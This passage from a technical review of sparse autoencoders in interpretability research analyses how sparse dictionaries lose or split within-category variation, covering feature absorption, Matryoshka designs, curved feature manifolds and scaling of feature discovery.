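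At realistic sizes, the bound is often too loose to be informative. With 64 directions, it exceeds 100% once K reaches 6. In GPT-2 Small, which has 767 directions besides v₁, the bound is 70% at K = 32 and exceeds 100% once K reaches 47. Researchers often train SAEs on that model with K between 32 and 128.

A closer estimate, which is not in the paper, uses the fact that with many directions, keeping the largest coordinates is nearly the same as applying a fixed threshold. To keep a fraction p of the coordinates, choose t (in standard deviations) so that 2(1 − Φ(t)) = p. The retained share is then about

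p + 2tφ(t).

Keeping K = 32 of k = 767 coordinates retains about a quarter of the energy, while keeping 32 of 10,000 retains only about 3%. If K grows in proportion to k, however, the share settles at a constant, which is 44% when the largest tenth of the coordinates are kept and 93% when the largest half are kept. The theorem's pessimistic limit therefore applies only if K is fixed or grows more slowly than k.

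The synthetic clusters of Hindupur and colleagues test this well because each was a Gaussian cloud spread evenly over a different number of directions, with a similar total variance. By the estimate above, an ideal TopK code would explain 80% of a cluster's variance by keeping about a third of its coordinates, or roughly 40 out of 126. Their trained TopK SAEs needed more latents than the cluster had directions, so trained SAEs can lose more spread-out variation than the idealised model predicts. This is possibly because the clusters had to share a dictionary, whereas the model has a single category with a perfect set of atoms.

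### Amplitude, frequency and the missing axes

In the theorem, whether a feature survives depends on its strength, not on how common it is. Every activation in the model belongs to the category, and the code for each one depends only on the sizes of its coordinates. The shared direction survives because its strength of 1 is above the threshold of 0.25. If its strength were 0.2, the penalty would remove it from every example, even though every example contains it.

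Rare features can survive as well as shared ones. Suppose that each of the 64 directions of variation is absent from 63 dogs out of 64 and has a strength of +1 or −1 in the remaining one. Each direction then has the same variance as in the Gaussian model, 1/64, and the average energy of the variation is still 1. But whenever a direction is present, its latent has a magnitude of 0.75, so the variation keeps 56% of its energy. That is the same share as the shared direction keeps, and nearly fifty times as much as in the Gaussian case. This example is not in the paper, but it uses the same dictionary and penalty. The penalty removes variation made up of many small coordinates at once, but it does not remove a feature just for being uncommon, provided the dictionary has an atom for it.

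The Gaussian assumption also means that training does not favor one set of atoms over another. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, explains that rotating a set of independent Gaussian variables with equal variance does not change their distribution. Any other set of perpendicular axes for the subspace spanned by v₂ to v_k would therefore describe the data equally well and give the same average loss. The theorem shows that little of the variation survives in the code, but this variation contained no "true" features.

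Whether variation counts as spread out depends on the dictionary as well as on the data. Suppose a recurring offset, such as one that labradors might share, has length 1 and falls equally on 64 of the dictionary's atoms. Each coordinate is 0.125, which is below the threshold, so the whole offset disappears. If the dictionary is rotated so that one atom points along the offset, that atom's latent is 0.75 and the offset keeps 56% of its energy.

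Forré also gives conditions under which data do determine such axes in independent component analysis, which splits a vector into statistically independent sources. If the sources have no Gaussian part and their directions are linearly independent, the distribution of the data determines them up to order, scale, sign and a constant shift, even with added Gaussian noise. This suggests how the first two views could both hold in a single network. A category's variation might consist of distinct features and a diffuse Gaussian remainder, of which a dictionary can identify only the features. However, linearly independent directions cannot outnumber the dimensions, so the result does not cover superposition.

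### Changing the other assumptions

Ma and colleagues present their model as motivation for experiments and do not claim that it fully describes SAE training. They do not vary the model's assumptions, but its formulas can show what happens when each assumption fails.

The first assumption is that the variation spreads evenly. If the directions have different variances, each has its own u, equal to λ/2 divided by its standard deviation. Suppose that one of the 64 directions, perhaps the dog's size, accounts for half of the total variance, and the other 63 divide the rest equally. With λ = 0.5 and b = 1, the size direction keeps 55% of its energy, almost as much as the shared direction, while the others keep less than 0.1%. In total, about 27% of the variation's energy survives, compared with 1.2% when the spread is even. So a large enough difference between dogs can survive as well as something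 they have in common.

The preference for large differences comes partly from the squared error, which heavily penalises missing a large displacement. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) analyses a simpler problem that has no sparsity constraint but limits the number of dimensions the reconstruction can use. In that problem, keeping the directions with the most variance minimises the error. When all the variances are equal, keeping any one direction reduces the error as much as keeping any other.

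Changing the training objective can preserve more low-amplitude variation. Deshpande added a loss term that penalises differences between what a linear predictor could learn from the reconstruction and what it could learn from the original activation. In synthetic data, the researcher can specify which group of features the term should protect. When those features had low amplitude, the term reduced the median distortion of predictions about them by 25%, with no measurable increase in reconstruction error. This suggests that sparsity does not account for all of the loss of low-amplitude variation.

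In real models, the variance is extremely uneven. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. Their TopK SAEs reconstructed this direction almost perfectly, as the formula predicts for a direction with so much variance, and it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error.

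This unevenness comes from massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, so it may have little to do with variation inside a category. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position of each text lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Mentions of dogs later in the text would hardly differ along that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the share remained at 99.7% without the first position.

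Another assumption is that b stays fixed as k grows, so each new direction reduces the variance of the existing ones. If new directions add variance of their own, b grows with √k, and both σ and u stay constant. With b = 2 for 64 directions and b = 3 for 144, u is 1 in both cases and the variation keeps 15% of its energy, as it did with 16 directions. The total energy retained therefore rises with k, and at 144 directions it is 1.36, more than twice the 0.56 that remains of the shared direction. Whether the loss is exponential depends on how the total variation in real activations changes with the number of directions, which the model does not determine.

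A smaller penalty has a similar effect. With 64 directions and b = 1, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the retained share from 1.2% to 15%, and lowering it to 0.125 raises the share to 42%. The code also becomes denser, as the average number of active variation latents rises from about 3 to 20 and then to 39. In practice, researchers choose one λ for all inputs, usually to reach a target average number of active latents, so they cannot lower it just for categories with a lot of variation.

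Hindupur and colleagues showed that a penalised SAE can keep evenly spread Gaussian variation. Across a range of settings, their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs explained at least 80% of the variance of nearly every cluster by activating more latents for clusters with more directions. In the model of Ma and colleagues, explaining 80% of the variance requires u to be below about 0.52, which leaves about 60% of the coordinates active. For the cluster with 126 directions, that is around 76 latents. An SAE trained on five clusters that never occur together can activate that many for one cluster. An SAE on a language model often has between 32 and 128 active latents for everything the activation contains, so it could hardly use 76 of them for the differences among dogs.

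### Larger dictionaries

The last assumption is that the dictionary has only k perpendicular atoms. In a wider dictionary, the extra atoms can point in directions between v₂ and v_k. With enough of them, some atom will lie close to almost any variation, even if no direction recurs.

Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, worked out how many atoms this takes. They start from a dictionary so dense that every vector has an atom close to it. They subtract the best multiple of that atom, then repeat the process on what remains, using the same dictionary. Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the squared error. They show that a few atoms suffice for any vector if the number of atoms in the dictionary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The exponent can be arbitrarily small, although a smaller one means more steps. In this limit, a sparse code can represent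 variation no matter how spread out it is.

By their formula, which becomes exact only in high dimensions, a dictionary needs about 2^(n/2) atoms to halve the squared error using one atom per example, where n is the number of directions in the variation. That is about 256 atoms for 16 directions and 17 million for 48, which is close to the size of the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. For 144 directions it is about 5 × 10²¹. A very wide dictionary could store a category's variation if that variation had at most a few dozen directions, but most of the dictionary's atoms would have to go to that one category. Those atoms would also cover the cloud of examples without matching any distinct feature in it.

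For dictionaries of ordinary size, a result from signal processing limits what any choice of atoms can achieve. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, considered Gaussian data spread evenly over N dimensions, and a dictionary of M atoms from which each code may use K. Whatever the atoms are, and however well the encoder chooses among them, the share of the variance left unexplained is at least

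c(1 − K/N), where c = J^(−2/(N−K)) · (K/N)^(K/(N−K)).

Here J is the number of ways to choose K atoms out of M. With N = 768, as in GPT-2 Small, and K = 64, a dictionary of 3,072 atoms leaves at least 30% of the variance unexplained. Sixteen times as many atoms lower this minimum only to 18%. By the TopK estimate above, a dictionary of 768 perpendicular atoms leaves about 61% unexplained. Extra atoms could therefore retain considerably more of the variation than the model of Ma and colleagues allows, but the returns diminish quickly.

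This minimum can also be used to check whether real activations resemble an evenly spread Gaussian, though neither paper does this. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 3,072 latents, 64 of them active, on a middle layer of GPT-2. The SAEs left unexplained about 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction. No dictionary of that size could leave less than 30% of an evenly spread Gaussian unexplained, so the activations must have more structure than such a Gaussian, such as uneven variances, recurring directions or both. However, the measurement pools tokens from all kinds of text, and part of this structure must be the differences between categories. The variation among mentions of dogs alone could still be much closer to the even spread that the theorem assumes.

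## The view that variation within a category is divided among more latents

Ma and colleagues studied what a sparse code loses when the set of atoms is small and fixed. In a wider dictionary, variation that a narrow dictionary did not separate often appears as new latents, each covering part of a category. On this view, the fine detail survives, but the latent for the whole category may disappear.

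### Feature splitting and feature absorption

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. In this pattern, called feature splitting, a latent in a narrow dictionary is replaced in a wider one by several more specific latents, whose atoms point in directions close to the original's. The wider dictionaries also covered new subjects, such as earthquakes, which had a group of latents with no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

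Splitting is not always a problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l. The two can be combined to represent "starts with L".

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named, is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, they found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

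They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent affected the answer far more than removing any other. After they took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's atom, removing the latent had no significant effect. The reconstruction therefore preserved the first-letter information and the model used it, but the latent that a researcher would have monitored did not activate.

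Chanin and colleagues isolated the cause in a small experiment. They generated data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. They then made one feature fire only when another, its parent, was also active, without changing how often either fired. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's atom became the sum of both directions. Sparsity alone was therefore not enough for recovery. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee does not apply here either, because it requires every combination of features to occur, and the child never occurs without its parent.

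The penalty explains why. Suppose that "dog" and the labrador offset are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a mention of a labrador is their sum. With λ = 0.5, a dictionary with one atom for each direction gives both latents a value of 0.75, and the total loss is 0.875. If the labrador atom points along the sum instead, a single latent with a value of 1.16 represents the mention, and the loss falls to 0.645. The loss on mentions of other dogs is unchanged, and the dictionary has the same number of atoms.

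Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing an SAE's width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both be optimal

Dorrell derives splitting and absorption from a more general condition. His analysis leaves out the encoder and assumes that each activation gets its best non-negative code. At an optimum, no small change to the latents can lower the loss. He applies this to changes that mix the activity of some latents into another, and gets a rule relating the angles between atoms to when their latents fire.

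The rule for a latent d first divides every other latent by its average over the data and subtracts 1. Each input on which d is off then gives a point with one coordinate for each of those other latents. The negated cosine similarities between d's atom and the other atoms must form a point inside the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

With only two latents, the hull is an interval. If θ is the angle between the atoms, then

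1 − cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of z₂ / mean(z₂) on inputs where z₁ = 0.

The left-hand side is at most 2. A latent that fires with strength 1 on 1% of inputs has a mean of 0.01, so the ratio is 100 when it fires and 0 when it does not. If it sometimes fires while the other latent is off, and both are sometimes off together, the interval runs from 0 to 100 and any angle is acceptable. Independent sparse features therefore pass easily, which agrees with the recovery view.

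Let z₁ be "dog" and z₂ be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the interval contains only 0. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent that fires only when another one does.

Splitting removes the conflict by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed. Absorption keeps a latent that looks like "dog" but switches it off for labradors, so it represents "any dog except a labrador". In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive. Dorrell proves that mutually exclusive latents satisfy the condition if their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs activate none of the latents.

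The condition rules out perfect hierarchies, but a single exception can be enough to satisfy it. If "labrador" fires at full strength on one input where "dog" is off, perhaps because the text is about the Canadian region, the interval again reaches 100 and the pair passes. Passing does not make the pair optimal, because the penalty still favors absorption in many imperfect hierarchies. In the example with λ = 0.5, absorption gives a lower total loss than two perpendicular atoms unless at least 39% of the inputs with the labrador offset lack the "dog" direction. (This figure comes from applying the loss to the example, not from Dorrell's paper.)

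### Testing the condition on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell tested the two-latent condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on GPT-2 Small's activations for OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. He ran the SAE on 65,024 tokens of similar text and compared every pair of latents that each fired on more than 0.5% of those tokens. About 3,700 latents met this cut-off, giving 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and there were still no violations.

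Violations appeared on unfamiliar text. One latent responds to foreign words in English prose, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it fired so widely that it was active wherever a latent for English grammatical words like "as" was active. On Python code, a latent for stray spaces fired everywhere that a latent normally responding to islands and beaches did. German Wikipedia also produced violations, but English Wikipedia did not. Applying the SAE to earlier layers of GPT-2 produced violations too, with 22 violating pairs two layers earlier and 146 four layers earlier.

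The failures on unfamiliar data show that the test can detect a hierarchy. Its clean result on familiar text is weaker evidence for the theory, because a single exceptional token lets a pair pass. The test also excluded nearly two-thirds of the latents because they fired too rarely, and a latent for a dog breed would probably be among them.

### Opposed pairs for variation that is nearly always present

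Some variation within a category is too common to suit a sparse code. Every dog has a size, for example, so a latent for size would have to be active on every dog. Dorrell cites experiments by Sun and colleagues (2025) on the Gemma 2 models, in which SAEs learned latents that were active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These latents came in pairs with opposite atoms, and the pairs disappeared when latents could take negative values.

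Dorrell fully solves the problem for data along a single line. Reaching the lowest loss takes at most two latents, however many are available, and these point in opposite directions from the constant b. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If b is −1, one latent can represent every value, with an average activity of 1. If b is 0, two opposed latents are needed, but their combined average activity is only 0.5, which halves the penalty.

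When λ is small, the best b is the median. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise, the data fall on both sides of b and the dictionary uses a pair of latents. Neither latent in the pair fires on more than half of the inputs, which matches the upper limit in the Gemma experiments. So a pair of latents for size could be a single graded feature split at the size of a typical dog.

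### One atom for every ray

More dimensions give more directions to divide among latents. Suppose an input activates two latents with different atoms, and spare latents are available. A new atom pointing along their combined contribution gives the same reconstruction with less total activity, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. Repeating this replacement leaves at most one active latent per input. Inputs can share an atom only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at b, so a faint and a strong version of the same activation could share a latent, but a black labrador and a yellow one could not. Dorrell shows that this solution is the best possible once the dictionary is wide enough.

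Sparse dictionary learning does not preserve even independent features in this limit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on each input. With nine latents, it can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that only one fires. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the total activity falls from 2 to 1.41. The six original features can therefore be stable in a narrow dictionary but be replaced by their combinations in a wider one. The uniqueness theorems do not cover this case because they apply only to dictionaries with no more atoms than there are features.

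Splitting stops when no new latent can lower the loss. In the convention used here, a new latent helps only if some input's residual is longer than λ/2. This is because the most useful new atom for an input points along its residual, and soft-thresholding sets the atom's latent to the residual's length minus λ/2, or to zero if that is negative. Dorrell also proves a converse: if a dictionary is locally optimal and no residual is longer than λ/2, no dictionary of any width has a lower loss.

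### Whole vectors instead of single coordinates

This threshold is the same λ/2 that removes spread-out variation in the model of Ma and colleagues, where each coordinate has to exceed it separately. In a dictionary that can grow, the length of the whole residual has to exceed it, and many small coordinates can add up to a long vector.

In the earlier example with 64 directions of variation and λ = 0.5, most coordinates fall below the threshold, and the fixed dictionary retains 1.2% of the variation's energy. The residual, however, has a length of about 0.99, four times the threshold. Adding an atom that points along the whole activation reduces the loss on that example from about 1.43 to 0.64 and retains 68% of the energy of both the variation and the shared direction. The "dog" latent no longer fires, because the new atom now represents the shared direction along with the variation.

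An atom made for one example is useful only if similar examples recur, as with the labrador offset. In a smooth Gaussian cloud, no two examples lie on the same ray, so splitting could continue until every training example had its own atom. Even approximate coverage requires a number of atoms that grows exponentially with the number of directions. Jeong and Kim's formula implies that halving the squared error for 64 directions would take about four billion atoms if each example is reconstructed from a single atom.

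The two results therefore seem compatible, although neither Dorrell nor Ma and colleagues draw this inference. Both start from the same loss. When variation recurs in a limited number of forms, or covers only a few dimensions, a wider dictionary can divide it among new latents. When it spreads smoothly over many dimensions, no practical width is enough, and the code loses most of it, much as the fixed dictionary does. Which outcome is more common depends on how real activations vary within a category.

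### Curved features in Llama 3.1 8B

Some of the variation in real models is smooth and has few dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied nine feature manifolds in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the model's activations, the days of the week form a circle, years form a helix and temperatures form a line. When the researchers moved an activation along one of these curves, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests the model uses the curve.

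They trained 25 SAEs of five types on these activations: ReLU with a penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input) and Matryoshka (a nested design). The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents and captured between 84% and 96% of the variance. They used only those above 85% in the analysis.

An SAE could represent a curved feature with a small, fixed group of latents whose atoms span the space around it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The SAE could instead tile the curve, using different latents for different stretches. In the intermediate case, which they call dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap and no compact group accounts for the whole feature.

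To see which of these happened, they reconstructed each feature from a growing set of latents, at each step adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the set had more latents than the feature had dimensions, so on average the SAEs were in the diluted regime. Individual latents still behaved like local detectors. For years, some responded to the final digit, and so fired on one year in each decade, while others responded to the decade itself. For weekdays, different latents dominated around different days.

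Tiling a circle with more latents reduces their total activity, but by less each time. Suppose a feature moves around a circle of radius 1, and non-negative latents must reconstruct it exactly. The average total activity is 1.27 with four evenly spaced atoms, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with sixteen, and it cannot fall below 1. In theory, splitting continues as long as there are new points on the circle. But in a dictionary of limited width, a latent soon becomes more useful elsewhere, so how finely training divides a circle depends on what else competes for latents.

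Tiling also offers a reason why dictionaries differ. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types, the SAEs had divided the same curve in different places. Their atoms matched only weakly, but the latents' joint activity on a given curved feature matched much better.

### Whether any width gives the right latents

If latents keep changing as the dictionary widens, it is unclear which width shows the network's own features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They argue that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce such a set.

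Their test of completeness, SAE stitching, moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates something already there, so the researchers use it to replace its counterparts in the narrower SAE. They tried this on SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents, and on two for Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, an added latent tended to help if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the narrower SAE.

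They turned an SAE of 768 latents into one of 12,288 in four stages by adding and swapping latents in this way. Adding new latents improved the reconstruction and raised the number of latents active per input. Swapping in the wider SAE's versions of existing latents improved the reconstruction further, on average, and lowered the number active. Greater width therefore filled gaps and also re-encoded old information more sparsely, as the splitting view predicts.

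Some of the swapped latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To examine such cases, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. The meta-SAE split the atom of an "Einstein" latent into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts it found resembled latents from narrower SAEs.

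This is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain combinations, but it doesn't establish that the parts are more fundamental, because a meta-SAE is trained to fit sparse sums to any set of atoms it is given. The network might well store something about Einstein that no list of general properties includes. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

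### Nested dictionaries

Another response is to change the training so that it keeps broad latents alongside narrow ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries. The smallest might use the first 2,000 latents, the next one the first 8,000, and so on up to the full width. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and training minimises their errors together.

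This removes much of the reward for absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador". If "dog" stays off when a labrador appears, that dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error in the earlier example is 2. If "dog" fires at full strength, the error is 1. With λ = 0.5, absorption would reduce the penalty by about 0.29 but increase the error by 1.

Bussmann and colleagues tested nested SAEs on synthetic data with parent and child features, similar to the data of Chanin and colleagues. An ordinary SAE switched parents off when their children appeared, but the nested SAE did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results for the language model Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Nested SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other types, and usually ranked at or near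 the top in detecting known concepts with a few latents. Their performance also held steady or improved as width increased. Some absorption and redundancy remained.

Nesting appears to worsen reconstruction only slightly. Among the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained with 32,768 latents, the nested ones captured about one percentage point less variance than BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. But nesting did not give curved features a compact representation. It helps when variation has levels, like dogs and breeds, but weekdays form a circle with no levels.

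### Whether broad latents return without nesting

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that ordinary SAEs lose broad latents only temporarily as the dictionary grows. In their theory, activations are sparse sums of fixed features, and a dictionary recovers the most common ones first. For example, the features might be "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the three, a dictionary learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, it can represent each feature separately, and the general latent returns.

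This contradicts Dorrell's conclusion because the two analyses minimise different losses. Dorrell's loss penalises all activity, so a single "pet plus dog" latent always incurs a smaller penalty than separate "pet" and "dog" latents firing together. Peng and colleagues only cap the number of active latents, as TopK does, so firing "pet" alongside "dog" adds no penalty if both fit within the cap. Separate latents also reconstruct better when the strengths of the two features vary independently, because a single latent cannot represent that variation.

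They tested the theory with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every wider SAE, so most did not split away. The latent for the prefix "a" changed with SAE width as predicted. With 512 latents, one latent fired on 88% to 100% of the examples for each of four longer prefixes, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the best general latent fired on every "ah" example but only 24% to 39% of those for the other prefixes. With 131,072, a general latent again fired on at least 93% of the examples for each prefix.

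The widest SAE also had 128 active latents per input, compared with 32 in the SAE that lost the general latent. When Peng and colleagues also gave the narrower SAEs 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. The tight limit on active latents may therefore have caused more of the splitting than the width did.

Absorption in Gemma-2-2B also depends on the limit on active latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 SAEs with the first-letter task in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. As the number of active latents increased, the share of a narrow latent's tokens on which the broad latent also fired rose from 41% to 91% and then to 99%. By the last stage, though, the latents had begun to mix unrelated meanings.

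Their results also complicate the explanation by hierarchy. Almost none of the latents that took over from a first-letter latent were its true children, and about half of their tokens did not start with the letter. In one TopK SAE, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S. A latent for the fragment "st" covered 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding". In TopK SAEs, the S latent usually had a positive value on the tokens it missed, but other latents had higher values and filled the available places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can come from overlap between the SAE's own categories, which need not form the same tree as human ones.

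## How common a concept must be to get its own latent

The recovery theorems require that few features are active on each input and that each feature appears in enough samples, but no feature has to be common. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features has to leave some out. Training lowers the average loss, which favours features that occur often. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens almost never adds to the number of active features, so it doesn't hinder recovery, but an SAE with a million latents will probably have no latent for it.

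### One latent per feature

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the choice of features as an allocation problem. Feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss from that feature, when it occurs, if the dictionary gives it nᵢ latents. The best dictionary of width N minimises

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N.

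The loss splits this way only if each latent serves a single feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Feature absorption and superposition both break these assumptions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. If a feature has no latent, the squared error is 1 whenever it occurs. One latent can reconstruct it exactly, which leaves only the penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't lower the loss further. Giving feature i a latent therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the probability that the feature occurs. With N latents, the average loss is lowest when each of the N most frequent features gets one.

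A feature's strength also matters, although the model omits it. If feature i has strength aᵢ and its latent takes its optimal soft-thresholded value, the latent lowers the average loss by pᵢ(aᵢ − λ/2)². With λ = 0.5, a latent for a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss as much as one for a feature of strength 1 that occurs 5.4 times as often. A rare feature can therefore get its own latent if the network represents it strongly enough.

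Testing the prediction requires data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature fires on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000. On average, 34 features fire on each input. Some features fire together more often than chance, and about two-thirds of all features belong to hierarchies. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this benchmark and adopts the allocation view, assuming that such SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

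Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not learn features cleanly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent as a detector of the feature its atom matched best. The nested Matryoshka design did best among the SAE types, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same activations, averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly.

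One reason for the gap is that a narrow dictionary mixes features. Suppose "dog" has a latent, "leash" has none, and a leash appears in 30% of the inputs about dogs. If both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, leaving out the leash adds 0.30 to the average squared error on those inputs. Tilting the "dog" atom so that it always adds 0.3 of the leash direction lowers the added error to 0.21. The allocation model rules out such mixtures because it assigns every latent to one feature, but in practice a feature without its own latent can still affect the atoms of features that have one.

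### When one feature can use many latents

An on-or-off feature needs only one latent, but a curved feature, or manifold, can use many. Michaud and colleagues describe this with two power laws. They assume that the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so frequencies fall more steeply when α is larger. They also assume that the loss on a manifold with n latents is n^−β. When β is small, each extra latent helps only slightly, but the improvement continues for a long time.

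The simplest case has one manifold, which is also the most common feature, while all the others are on-or-off. Measure frequencies relative to the manifold's, and ignore the penalty on the other features. If the manifold already has n latents, another one lowers the loss by about βn^−(1+β). If the dictionary has already found the D most common features, a latent for the next one lowers the loss by about D^−(1+α). In the best allocation these two gains are equal. When β is less than α, the manifold ends up with almost all the latents, so n is close to N and

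D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

Because the exponent is below 1, the share of latents that represent new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary widens. When β is greater than α, the gains from adding latents to the manifold diminish sooner, and D grows in proportion to N.

Michaud and colleagues adapt Ari Brill's 2024 analysis of how neural networks divide their capacity and find the same two regimes when every feature is a manifold. Each feature receives latents in proportion to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). The total loss falls as N^−β if β < α and as N^−α if α < β. The loss falls smoothly in both regimes, so one cannot tell from a good scaling curve whether the SAE is still finding new features.

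With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent for D is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. A dictionary ten times as wide then discovers five times as many features, and one a thousand times as wide discovers 126 times as many. In a simulation with a single manifold and α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features when β was much smaller than α. Setting the two gains above equal gives a similar figure of 2.9 million for β = 0.05. About 97% of the latents would then describe a single feature, the manifold.

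### Circles, spheres and changes in length

Whether this could happen in practice depends on how many latents an SAE can use to represent a real manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. As the earlier calculation suggests, the loss kept falling slightly as more latents tiled the circle, and levelled off only after there were dozens of them.

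Higher-dimensional spheres could use far more latents. For spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a β of roughly 0.05. At that rate, going from 100 latents to 10,000 lowers the loss by only about a fifth, but this might still be a larger reduction than the same latents could achieve by representing very rare features.

When the points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, which is enough for a pair of opposite atoms along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. Features in real models probably vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that manifolds won't use up most of a dictionary.

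The encoder may be the reason, although the paper does not examine this. If a latent's encoder direction has length 1, the latent needs a threshold below 0.5 to fire on a point of length 0.5 in that direction. But it will then fire on points of length 2 at angles of up to about 75 degrees, so it cannot cover a narrow arc at every length. Dorrell's analysis allows latents to tile narrow arcs because it leaves out the encoder. TopK chooses latents by comparing them with one another, so changes in length might affect it less, but Michaud and colleagues did not test it.

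They leave open which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of most manifolds. They tried to estimate α from Gemma Scope, a public collection of Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. When they ranked the latents by firing frequency, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They read these slopes as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but the model defines the slope as −(1 + α), which would make α negative. A negative α would mean that rare features are common enough for the number of discovered features to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Neither reading is reliable, because absorption and tiling also distort latent frequencies.

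A more speculative estimate uses the rate at which language models improve with size, on the theory that this rate reflects how often the skills they learn are needed. Published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 would then be values of α. With β = 0.05, D would grow as N^0.98 or N^0.78, so the problem could range from negligible to serious.

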